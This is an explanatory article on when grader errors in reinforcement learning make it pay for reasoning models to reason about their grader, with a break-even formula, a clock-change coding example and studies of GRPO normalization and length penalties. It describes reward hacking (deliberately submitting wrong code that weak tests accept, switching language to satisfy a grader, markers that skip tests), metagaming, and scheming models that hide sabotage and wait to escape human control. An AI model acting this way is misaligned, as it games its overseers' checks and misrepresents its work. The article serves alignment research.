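# How Large and Frequent Grader Errors Must Be to Favor Reasoning About the Grader

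## What is grader-directed reasoning, and why would grader errors reward it?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before giving a final answer. In much of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the working can take any form that leads to a good score.

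Some of that working may concern the *grader*, which is whatever assigns the reward: a test suite, an answer checker, a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) or a second language model acting as judge. Papers often call it a "verifier". A model given a programming problem can work on the problem, or it can consider which tests will run on its program and write something that passes them. In *task-directed reasoning*, the model tries to do the task as asked and doesn't consider the grader. In *grader-directed reasoning*, it considers how the grader will score its output and chooses the output for that score.

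All of these graders make mistakes, and a mistake can reward a model more for thinking about the grader than for simply doing the work. Thinking about the grader also has drawbacks. It is still an open question how large and frequent the mistakes must be for the gain to outweigh those drawbacks, and nobody has published a direct measurement.

### How a score changes the way a model reasons

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, describe the loop behind most open reasoning models. The *policy*, meaning the model under training seen as a probability distribution over outputs, receives a prompt and produces a group of outputs, say eight. Each attempt is an *episode*, also called a rollout. The grader gives output $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it refuses. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO)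 then computes an *advantage* for each output in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, called the *baseline*, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and an advantage of larger magnitude produces a larger change. An output therefore becomes more likely only if it scores above the average of the policy's other attempts at the same task. If all eight outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

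The training update applies to the whole output, including the reasoning. If a model writes a paragraph about hidden tests and then a program that the grader accepts, that paragraph becomes more likely too, whether or not it helped. Over many episodes, these coincidences tend to cancel out, and the kinds of reasoning that correlate with higher reward become more common. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what models pursue, describes this as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that gain influence when the behavior they cause earns reward.

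### A task with a hole in its tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes two local times in New York and returns the number of hours between them. Clocks there change twice a year, so only 23 hours pass between noon on the Saturday before the spring change and noon on Sunday. None of the grader's three tests spans a clock change, so a program that just subtracts one time from the other passes even though it is wrong.

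In a task-directed attempt, the model recalls the clock changes, works out the rule and writes code for it. The code is fiddly and occasionally has a bug that breaks ordinary dates as well. In a grader-directed attempt, the model guesses that a short test suite probably covers only ordinary dates, and deliberately submits plain subtraction.

In an example with invented numbers, six of eight attempts are task-directed and two are grader-directed. Three of the task-directed attempts produce a fully correct program, and the other three fail on ordinary dates. Both grader-directed attempts submit plain subtraction. The table gives the advantages under the current test suite and under a repaired suite with a fourth test that spans a clock change.

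| | Three tests, none spanning a clock change | Fourth test added |
|---|---|---|
| Task-directed attempts accepted | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Grader-directed attempts accepted | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Baseline | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Average advantage, task-directed | −0.26 | +0.26 |
| Average advantage, grader-directed | +0.77 | −0.77 |

One missing test reverses the direction of learning. Without that test, the update reinforces deliberate subtraction and the reasoning behind it, and on average it makes serious attempts to handle clock changes less likely.

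The repaired suite also shows why a perfect grader seems to give grader-directed reasoning no extra reward. If the grader accepts every correct program and rejects all others, only a correct program can pass, so reasoning about the tests can at best lead indirectly to the daylight-saving rule. This holds strictly only when the task description contains everything the grader requires. Descriptions are often vague, for example about whether the function should round to whole hours, and a good guess about what the tests expect can resolve the ambiguity even when the tests are sound.

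Exploiting the hole in the grader gives an advantage only if task-directed programs sometimes fail. If all six had passed, all eight rewards would be 1 and exploiting the hole would earn no extra reward. So the "size" of an error here is the difference in reward between grader-directed and task-directed reasoning on that task, and it shrinks as the policy gets better at the task.

None of this is visible in the training log, which records a 1 for both plain subtraction and a correct program. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the observations available during training against a fixed, imperfect grader are generally not enough to detect the errors it accepts. Their remedy requires outside information from audits that check some outputs for correctness.

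### Which errors a policy can exploit

Plain subtraction in the example is a *false positive*, a wrong output that the grader rewards. A *false negative* is a correct output that the grader rejects, as when a checker whose answer key has "1/2" marks "0.5" wrong. Whether the error follows a pattern matters more here than which type it is.

A *random* error depends on nothing about the output except whether it is right. A test server that crashes now and then and reports a pass would produce errors of this sort. Let $\rho^+$ be the rate at which wrong outputs earn reward and $\rho^-$ the rate at which right outputs lose it. A right output then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one $\rho^+$, and the gap between them is

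$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

This is Youden's $J$, the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Gupta and Joshi explain that the baseline removes the constant part of the reward and leaves a learning signal scaled by $J$ (dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor). With $\rho^+$ at 5% and $\rho^-$ at 10%, $J$ is 0.85, and the policy learns the right thing from a somewhat weaker signal. Reasoning about the grader doesn't help the policy exploit errors like these, because every wrong output is equally likely to be marked correct.

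A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the output or the task. In the example, the suite accepts plain subtraction every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a real example in MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang compared the results of these tests with those of an extended suite of roughly a hundred tests per problem, and trained small models using each suite as the grader. A wrong program that passes the weak tests will pass them on every attempt, so training keeps rewarding that program on that task, and the error does not average out as random noise does.

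A systematic error is *exploitable* when the policy can learn to trigger it for reward. Many systematic errors are not exploitable. For example, if the answer key to a math problem contains a misprint, the grader will reward the misprinted number, but a policy that cannot guess that number will never get the reward.

The missing clock-change test doesn't lower a perfect programmer's score, but a test that requires a wrong result does, because the correct program fails it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward includes the number of tests passed, where some of the tests are erroneous. An agent that aims only to pass the correct tests earns less than it could, however skilled it becomes, so considering the grader remains an advantage on such tasks.

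Systematic false negatives can also reward attention to the grader. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that rejected correct answers written in English. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy learned to answer in Chinese. Its answers were still correct, and the change of language served only to raise the score.

### An exploit is not proof of thinking about the grader

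A rewarded mistake is not always a sign of grader-directed reasoning. In another of their setups, Egashira and colleagues had the grader reward any output that contained a certain keyword, whether or not the output was correct. A policy that happens to write the word will get more reward when it does, so training will make the word more frequent, and the model doesn't need to represent a grader for this to happen.

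The MBPP results look similar. Zhang found that the share of rewarded false positives was at its long-run level within the first training steps and did not grow over 400 steps. Models already wrote the same wrong programs before this training, and the programs read as honest attempts. Zhang suggests, as an exploratory interpretation, that the reward selected errors the models were already making. In the running example, a model that forgets about daylight saving submits plain subtraction and gets the same reward as a model that chose it on purpose. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were short, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger model would do with the same tests.

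Models can also reason about the grader without successful reward hacking. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. In one test, a model given a software task with no solution reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after submission and whether they would catch its workaround. Such reasoning became more common during the training of the o3 model, while the rate of observed successful reward hacking stayed very low. A model can also reason at length about a grader and be wrong about it.

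We therefore cannot tell from outputs alone which kind of reasoning produced them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the well-known example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

Habit and reasoning produce different results when the tasks change. A habit of plain subtraction earns no reward on a sorting problem, but a habit of considering what the tests leave out might earn some, because it can find a gap in the tests that the policy has never encountered. This is the main reason to think that training on many different flawed tasks could favor the reasoning over a collection of separate tricks, though an argument about incentives does not establish that training finds the general strategy.

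### Where the question comes from

The argument that grader errors reward a whole way of thinking owes much to Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a very capable model that is trained on human ratings across a wide range of tasks and understands how its training works. Human raters make systematic errors. When they hold a false belief and the model has the right answer, the truthful answer scores lower than the one they expect. Cotra's example is a fifteenth-century Church training a model that discovers heliocentrism. In such cases, an honest model will get less reward than one that "plays the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible to the raters and disregarding their intent when it conflicts with reward.

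On this account, better raters do not remove the incentive, because the model can still exploit the errors that remain. Honesty can match the reward from playing the training game only if training contains no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would get more reward. If there are even a few such situations, the model gets the most reward by playing the game and watching for them. Some people Cotra spoke to objected that honest strategies might be simpler or more natural for training to find, but Cotra did not find the arguments compelling.

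If this is a claim about thresholds, it implies that the required error rate is practically zero. That follows if watching for errors takes no effort, which may be roughly true of the essay's hypothetical model, since facts about its own training are as obvious to it as the fact that objects fall. The assumption is much less accurate for a model that has to reason about the tests in words.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, drew the distinctions more sharply, counting a model as training-gaming only if it understands its training process and explicitly aims at some part of the process that assigns reward. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who works for good performance reviews, and a "training saint" to one who just wants to make good widgets but may get excellent reviews anyway. Carlsmith also stresses that reinforcement learning does not by itself make reward the model's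 goal. Similarly, a model may reason about the tests in one episode without valuing reward for its own sake. *Scheming AIs* mainly concerns models that game their training to gain power later, and it asks whether the extra reasoning this takes would hurt their performance.

The most direct drawback of grader-directed reasoning in general is that considering what the tests might contain uses part of a limited token budget that could have gone into the daylight-saving code. It can also lose reward in *honestly graded episodes*, those in which the grader makes no exploitable error and rewards only good work. If the test suite does include a clock change, an attempt that bet on plain subtraction fails where a careful one might have passed. Exploration is a separate obstacle, because training can reinforce only what the policy already does at least occasionally. If a model never considers the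 tests, training can't strengthen that reasoning, however exploitable the grader's errors are.

A model that habitually looks for grader errors uses tokens on this in every episode but gains only in episodes with an exploitable error, so the frequency of errors matters as well as their size. The *break-even error rate* is the share of episodes that must contain an exploitable error for the two kinds of reasoning to earn the same average reward.

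## At what error rate does reasoning about the grader break even?

The calculation starts from the behavioral selection model mentioned earlier, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in which training strengthens the patterns of thought that lead to rewarded behavior. Two patterns that produce the same outputs earn the same reward, so training strengthens them equally, whatever their motives. This is true even if one pursues reward for its own sake and the other is a patchwork of tricks, such as hardcoding the results that tests expect (Mallen and Shlegeris call this a "kludge"). The model leaves out any effect of a system's own reflection on what it pursues, but it shows that the quantity to compare is the average reward each way of reasoning earns.

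Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a more exact version for GRPO. They sort a model's outputs into recurring modes of reasoning and treat training as a competition among the modes. If $p_i$ is the share of outputs in mode $i$, $f_i$ is that mode's average advantage and $\bar f$ is the average over all modes, the shares follow an equation of roughly this form:

$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

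A mode's share grows if its advantage is above average and shrinks if it is below. With only two modes, the shares stop changing when both have the same average advantage, which is why break-even is set at equal average reward. Equal average advantage and equal average reward coincide only if every task gets the same weight, and GRPO does not weight tasks quite equally, as explained below.

Rad and colleagues assume random errors. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a matching analysis for exploitable errors the largest open problem in the field. The derivation below is original to this reference and much narrower than such an analysis, since it only compares average rewards at one point in training.

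### The break-even condition

We measure how much more or less reward grader-directed reasoning earns than task-directed reasoning. The earlier clock-change task illustrates each term.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the clock-change task |
|---|---|---|
| $e$ | Share of episodes with an exploitable error | The tests omit clock changes |
| $d$ | Chance of finding the error and using it | The model guesses the gap and submits plain subtraction |
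| $g$ | Reward gained by using it | A pass that serious code would often have missed |
| $c$ | Cost of the extra tokens in every episode, in units of reward | Less room for the daylight-saving code |
| $f$ | Chance of a mistaken exploit in an honestly graded episode | The model submits plain subtraction, but the tests do include a clock change |
| $l$ | Reward lost through that mistake | A pass that careful code might have earned |
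| $b$ | Average reward gained in honestly graded episodes by guessing what the grader checks | The model guesses correctly that the tests want whole hours |

In an episode with an exploitable error, grader-directed reasoning changes the average reward by $dg - c$. In an honestly graded episode, it changes it by $b - fl - c$. Weighting these by how often each kind of episode occurs gives the overall difference:

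$$\Delta = e\,(dg - c) + (1-e)\,(b - fl - c)$$

Setting $\Delta$ to zero and solving for $e$ gives the break-even rate:

$$e^* = \frac{c + fl - b}{dg + fl - b}$$

Reasoning about the grader becomes favorable above this error rate only if $dg + fl$ is greater than $b$. Otherwise, more errors make such reasoning less attractive, because the model gains more from guessing hidden requirements on sound tasks than from exploiting flawed ones.

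The same condition is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{e^*}{1-e^*} = \frac{c + fl - b}{dg - c}$$

The numerator is what the reasoning loses in an average honest episode, and the denominator is what it gains in an average flawed one. If it loses 1 unit in each honest episode and gains 30 in each flawed one, it needs at least one flawed episode for every 30 honest ones to break even. If $dg$ is smaller than $c$, the model loses reward even on flawed tasks, so no error rate is high enough to break even. If $b$ is larger than $c + fl$, the reasoning increases reward even on honest tasks, so the threshold is below zero.

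### Four cases with assumed values

All the values in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so a $c$ of 0.005 means the extra tokens lower the average reward by half a percentage point.

| Case | $c$ | $f$ | $l$ | $b$ | $d$ | $g$ | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.1% |
| Careful reasoner | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
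| Clumsy reasoner | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 21% |
| Middle case with useful guessing | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Below zero |

In the middle case, about three of every 100 episodes at the break-even rate contain an exploitable error. Exploiting those three gains about 1.47 units of reward. Token use over all 100 episodes subtracts 0.5, and mistaken exploits in the other 97 subtract 0.97. So about two-thirds of the loss from grader-directed reasoning here comes from being wrong about the grader, and a third from the tokens.

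The careful and clumsy reasoners face the same errors with the same payoff, but their thresholds differ by a factor of fifty. The same test suite could therefore be safe for one model and reward grader-directed reasoning in another. More capable models are probably closer to the careful case, since they should be better at telling a gap in the tests from a sound suite, but this is a guess about $f$ that can't be checked with the formula.

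In the last row, the model gains 0.02 from guessing what the grader checks and loses 0.015 from the reasoning, so it does better by thinking about the grader even when the grader never errs. The cause is a vague task description, and fixing the tests doesn't help. Measuring $b$ is also hard in practice, because a good guess about a hidden requirement looks much like a good reading of the task.

### The gain depends on the best alternative

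The gain $g$ is measured against what the model would otherwise have earned on the task, so it shrinks as the alternative improves.

Suppose an exploit always earns 1 on a flawed task and 0 on a sound one, and task-directed attempts have the same pass rate on both. Then $g$ is 1 minus the pass rate, and $l$ is the pass rate. If $c$, $f$ and $d$ keep their values from the middle case and $b$ is zero, the threshold rises steeply as the pass rate increases.

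| Pass rate of task-directed attempts | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 99% | 96% |

A model that nearly always succeeds would gain little by exploiting a flaw in the tests and would lose a lot by trying to exploit one that isn't there. By this calculation, even rare grader errors could make reasoning about the grader worthwhile on hard tasks.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) provides some experimental support. It studied small models that first hacked their reward, then went back to solving tasks legitimately, and in some runs returned to hacking. When the researchers replaced medium and hard tasks with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving tasks legitimately and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of the tasks, still returned to hacking. A second test limited how many correct outputs could contribute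 to each training update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking. These results are about hacking behavior, not the reasoning behind it, but they show that the value of an exploit depends on the supply of legitimate reward, as the formula requires.

The break-even rate changes during training because the supply does. Similarly, in Moya and colleagues' model of training against a faulty grader, the condition for reward hacking can hold at one point in a run and fail at another. The model divides accepted outputs into correct ones and hacks. Expected reward depends only on their total, so the total and the hacked share can grow together.

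The best alternative may be an unreflective habit, rather than honest work, that triggers the same errors without using any tokens to reason about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the test software to skip difficult tests. The honest-looking mistakes that Zhang found are an even simpler case.

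Suppose a habit catches half of the errors that grader-directed reasoning would find, never misfires on honest tasks and uses no extra tokens. Compared with this habit, the average gain from grader-directed reasoning in a flawed episode falls from 0.48 to 0.24, and the break-even error rate in the middle case rises from 3.1% to 6%. If the habit catches five-sixths of the errors, the break-even rate is about 17%. If it catches all of them, grader-directed reasoning adds only drawbacks and doesn't break even at any error rate.

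Few habits are that precise. At the other extreme, a model exploits indiscriminately, gaining 0.8 in every episode with a grader error and losing 0.5 in every episode without one. With the middle case's other values, reasoning about the grader earns more than both indiscriminate exploitation and honest work when between 3.1% and about 60% of episodes contain an error. Below that range, honest work earns more. Above it, errors are so common that checking for them wastes tokens. The reasoning is worthwhile only when the model has to tell flawed tasks from sound ones and no easily checked cue distinguishes them.

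Whether training favors habits or reasoning about the grader is an empirical question, and not all the evidence favors habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also tested two large models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained into reward hackers on coding tasks. When given opposing beliefs about what graders prefer, the hackers shifted their behavior towards the supposed preference substantially more than the unmodified models did. Fixed tricks would not obviously have this effect. But these models hacked extensively, so the result doesn't show the error rate at which reasoning about the grader breaks even.

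### How large does an error have to be?

In the formula so far, an error worth 0.8 counts forty times as much as one worth 0.02. Whether this is also true in training depends on the algorithm.

In GRPO, the division by the group's standard deviation can erase the size of an error. Suppose $G-1$ outputs in a group of $G$ get the same score and the last one scores higher by a margin $m$. The last output lies $m(G-1)/G$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $m\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The margin cancels:

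$$A = \frac{m(G-1)/G}{m\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

Suppose a judging model gives seven outputs 0.80 and the eighth 0.82, because the eighth contains a phrase that the judge slightly overrates. The eighth output's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1.00. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gives 2.47 in both cases.) The size of the margin affects the advantage only when it's so small that the constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator becomes noticeable. With two outputs per group, any pair of scores behaves this way, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation then preserves only the sign of the difference.

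*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same effect for reward models that give continuous scores. The division can magnify very small score differences to order one, so the policy learns from noise when those differences are mostly noise. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of outputs in that setting, but had little effect where rewards were sparse and reliable.

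The size of a grader error can matter under GRPO, because it cancels out only when the group is otherwise tied. The next table gives the difference in advantage between the favored output and the outputs it narrowly beats.

| Scores in a group of eight | Margin | Difference with division | Difference without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.80, one at 0.82 | 0.02 | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Seven at 0.80, one at 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.02 | 0.20 |
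| Four at 0, three at 1.00, one at 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When half of the group fails, the gap between failure and success sets the standard deviation, and a margin of 0.02 becomes almost negligible. But many groups are tied. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated that with a group size of eight, all outputs would get the same pass/fail reward in 44% of groups on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known solve rates. A purely pass/fail reward provides no learning signal in those groups. If the reward also has a small second component, such as a style score with a blind spot, that component determines their whole update.

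#### Small costs grow too

The division magnifies whatever separates the outputs, and that includes the cost of thinking. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, worked this out for a penalty on superfluous tokens. If every output in a group is correct, each reward is 1 minus a coefficient $\beta$ times the number of superfluous tokens $L_i$, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i \approx -\frac{L_i - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}$$

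where $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the group's mean and standard deviation of $L_i$. The coefficient has dropped out, so a tiny penalty pushes against long outputs as hard as a large one does. The cancellation doesn't extend to groups with mixed results. When Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO at two values of $\beta$, accuracy came out 4.0% higher with the smaller penalty and the reduction in length 4.4% smaller.

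A length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage, as if it were wrong. In an example from *DRPO* (2025) with three correct and three incorrect answers, a penalty lowers the rewards of the correct ones from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer still has a higher reward than any incorrect one, but its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), this can be unavoidable when, for example, 15 of 16 outputs are correct, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and some reward has to lie below the mean.

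In an otherwise tied group with one grader-directed output, that output scores slightly above the others if the model finds the error. If the model doesn't find it, the output scores lowest because of the penalty for its extra tokens. With the division, the positive advantage in the first case is about as large as the negative advantage in the second, so the reasoning gains on average only if it finds the error more than half the time. Without the division, a search that rarely succeeds could still gain on average if the reward for success were large enough.

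The effect on the threshold can be large. Suppose that on flawed tasks, a judge gives every ordinary output 0.80 and an exploit adds 0.02, with a token penalty of 0.005 subtracted from the score, and that sound tasks have pass/fail tests that half of the outputs pass. With the middle case's other values, reasoning about the grader breaks even when 68% of episodes are flawed if raw rewards are compared, and when about 5% are flawed if GRPO's division is applied. These values are also invented, but they show how a very small error could matter under one algorithm and be irrelevant under another.

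#### Algorithms without the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They argued that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, because their rewards vary little. Bay and Yearick report that on Big-Math, the division raises these questions' share of the learning signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

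Because of this weighting, equal average reward only approximates the break-even point under GRPO. In the middle case, the values of $g$ and $l$ are consistent with honest attempts passing flawed tasks 20% of the time and sound tasks 50% of the time. Rewards then have a standard deviation of 0.4 on flawed tasks and 0.5 on sound ones, so exploits on flawed tasks get more weight. Adjusting for this lowers the threshold from 3.1% to roughly 2.5%, a small change compared with the uncertainty in every other term.

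In Dr. GRPO, an output's advantage is proportional to the size of the grader's error. An output that scores 0.82 in a group with seven others at 0.80 has an advantage of 0.0175, and one that scores 1.00 has ten times as much. Advantages are also smaller overall than in GRPO. When one output passes and the rest of the group fails, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the reduction at nearly a factor of 3 in groups of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

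An algorithm called DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which the outputs are all correct or all incorrect, which is why Chang and colleagues chose it. In the remaining groups, a small penalty or scoring error stays small compared with the difference between passing and failing. This protects only against errors that adjust an output's score. If the flawed grader accepts a wrong program outright, the group counts as mixed and DAPO trains on it.

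Dropping the division also has side effects. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With standard GRPO, 76% of outputs were in the right format. Without the division, none were, even though the untrained model had managed about 5%. Call accuracy was nearly the same in both cases. *GDPO* attributes the format failure to unstable training, so the result isn't clean evidence that models fail to learn small rewards without the division. But it shows that the choice of normalization can determine whether a model learns a secondary part of its reward, and an exploitable error in a scoring rule is one such part.

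### What a static comparison leaves out

The formula assumes that both ways of reasoning are already common. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, the growth of a way of reasoning is proportional to its current share, so a rare one spreads slowly at first even when the error rate is above break-even. The formula also uses a single $e$ for all episodes. This suits a model that reasons about the grader on every task or on none, but it is misleading if a model can confine that reasoning to the kinds of task where errors are frequent, or if what it learns on those tasks spreads to the rest.

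Training time is also limited, and near break-even the reward difference is too small to change the reasoning quickly. In the middle case with 4% of episodes flawed, grader-directed reasoning earns 0.0046 more reward per episode than task-directed reasoning. If half of all outputs pass, chance alone typically produces a difference of that size between two samples of 24,000 episodes each. At 10% flawed, the difference is 0.034, about seven times as large, and the reasoning should spread about seven times as fast. A run of fixed length could therefore show clear growth at 10% and none at 4%, even though both rates are above break-even.

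## What does reasoning about the grader cost?

The middle case above assumed that extra tokens lower the average reward by 0.005 per episode and that mistaken exploits lower it by about twice as much. Published training recipes allow a rough check of the first number, but there is much less evidence about the second.

### Carlsmith's speed costs

The idea that reasoning about the grader takes extra work comes from the debate about scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith argues that a scheming model has to do reasoning that other models can skip. It has to work out that a high score in training serves its long-term goal, and keep checking for a good opportunity to escape human control. If it also sabotages its work in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in code, it has to plan the sabotage and avoid detection.

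Researchers call these burdens "speed costs", and Carlsmith interprets the term in two ways. The extra reasoning could lower the model's reward, or training could favor models that compute less even when the reward is the same. The token cost $c$ in the break-even formula covers only the effect on reward. If training also favors models that compute less at equal reward, the true thresholds are higher than the formula gives.

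Carlsmith imagines a network that passes each input through 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on it. If the network needs ten steps to decide to aim for reward, and does nothing useful until it has decided, it spends about 0.1% of its computation on the decision. Suppose this lowers the average reward by 0.001. In the middle case, the average gain on a flawed task is 0.48, so one flawed task in 480 would offset this loss.

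Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy. People who worry most about scheming tend to expect the cost to be small, because they think a capable model easily notices that a high score is useful. Carlsmith finds this plausible for deciding to aim for reward, but less plausible for spotting a safe moment to escape, especially if developers set traps. Carlsmith also doubts that training is sensitive to a difference of 0.1%, which could be smaller than the noise from choices such as when to stop training or how much reasoning to allow a model.

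Much of this cost doesn't apply to a model that only thinks about its tests. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen compares schemers with models that pursue reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Both have one simple goal that applies to every task. But a schemer also has to represent that reward is only a means to its long-term goal, and that it should stop pursuing reward if another strategy becomes better. Mallen expects this extra reasoning to atrophy if training never uses it, which would leave a model that pursues reward directly.

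In the clock-change example, a model that reasons directly about reward starts with what the tests check, while a schemer must first derive the value of reward from a distant goal. This extra step raises $c$ without making the model better at finding gaps in tests, so scheming has a higher break-even rate than plain grader-directed reasoning.

The derivation may not always take as much computation, though. Carlsmith points out that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" and reuse it. The results of a search for gaps are harder to reuse, because each test suite has different gaps.

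### Does writing the reasoning out make it more expensive?

Carlsmith's network does all its reasoning internally. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a response to Carlsmith, considers models that write out their reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. Its author guesses that speed costs don't matter for these models because they have plenty of room to think about other things. The author also predicts, with 75% confidence, that if a model started training with a short scheming passage at the beginning of its reasoning, about as much training as R1-Zero received would not remove the passage, even with a mild length penalty.

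Writing a passage takes more computation than ten steps inside a network, because the model runs in full for every token. A 100-token passage about the tests takes up 2% of a 5,000-token answer, twenty times the share in Carlsmith's example. But a model that writes can add 100 tokens until it nears its limit, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers has to take the ten steps from other work. Once the model has written down what it thinks the tests check, it can also refer back to that for the rest of the episode.

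Even near the limit, losing tokens may lower the reward only slightly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports tests of one model at several levels of reasoning effort. On MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens. The gain averages about 0.07 percentage points per 100 tokens, or 0.0007 in reward, but this average covers a wide range of response lengths, and the effort setting may also change how the model reasons.

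Early reasoning tokens improve accuracy more than later ones. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), a study of when models should stop reasoning, researchers forced models to answer math competition problems before they had finished their reasoning. The models answered 16% of the problems correctly with no reasoning and 86% at the point where further reasoning added little. Reasoning about the grader could therefore lower accuracy a lot if it displaces this early work, but it has almost no effect if it displaces a third check of the answer.

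Writing the reasoning out also makes it easier to penalize. JetBrains penalized a list of words that signal reflection when it trained the non-thinking version of its Mellum2 model (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Near the end of training, math outputs contained an average of 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Developers could make a similar list of words about tests and graders. But the Mellum2 figures count only words, and a model can stop using the listed words and still reason about the grader.

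An ordinary length penalty is less precise. *The Halt Vector* reports that such a penalty shortens only the tail of the reasoning, because a single reward for a 5,000-token output gives little information about where the model should have stopped. In its experiments, longer outputs reliably got lower advantages during training, yet the final model reasoned for as long as one trained without the penalty. This somewhat supports the forecast that a short passage at the start would remain.

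Length penalties can also remove too much reasoning. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that suggests search queries. It was trained with a fixed penalty on length, regardless of quality. The penalty eventually eliminated the reasoning phase, and the suggestions lost their connection to the user's input. Such a penalty would remove all written reasoning, including reasoning about the grader.

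### How much do current recipes penalize length?

One of the few recipes with published values is in *DAPO* (2025), where researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced the algorithm of that name. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. For an output of $L$ tokens, they add a length term:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\[6pt] -1 & L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

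Outputs of up to 16,384 tokens receive no length penalty. Beyond that, each additional 100 tokens lower the reward by 100/4,096, or about 0.024. The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2 here, so the penalty is 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) halves the penalty in the same way to apply it to rewards of 0 and 1. An output that reaches the end of the penalty range without exceeding it loses 0.5 on this scale, which is less than the 0.8 that an exploit gains in the middle case.

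A simpler method is to cut outputs off at a token limit. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an output gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise. How much 100 extra tokens lower the average reward depends on how many correct answers end just under the limit. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, and a tenth of those end within the last 1,000 tokens before the limit, spread evenly. Another 100 tokens would push 1% of the correct answers over the limit and lower the average reward by 0.005, the same as in the middle case.

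Truncation can become less of a problem during training. In the experiments in *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the limit at first, but the share dropped quickly as the model adapted.

Some developers penalize length from the first token. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), on models that reason about video, uses a penalty of 0.20 × (output length / 512) × the share of attempts in the group that were correct. If half were correct, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by about 0.02, assuming length is in tokens and the penalty enters the total reward at full weight.

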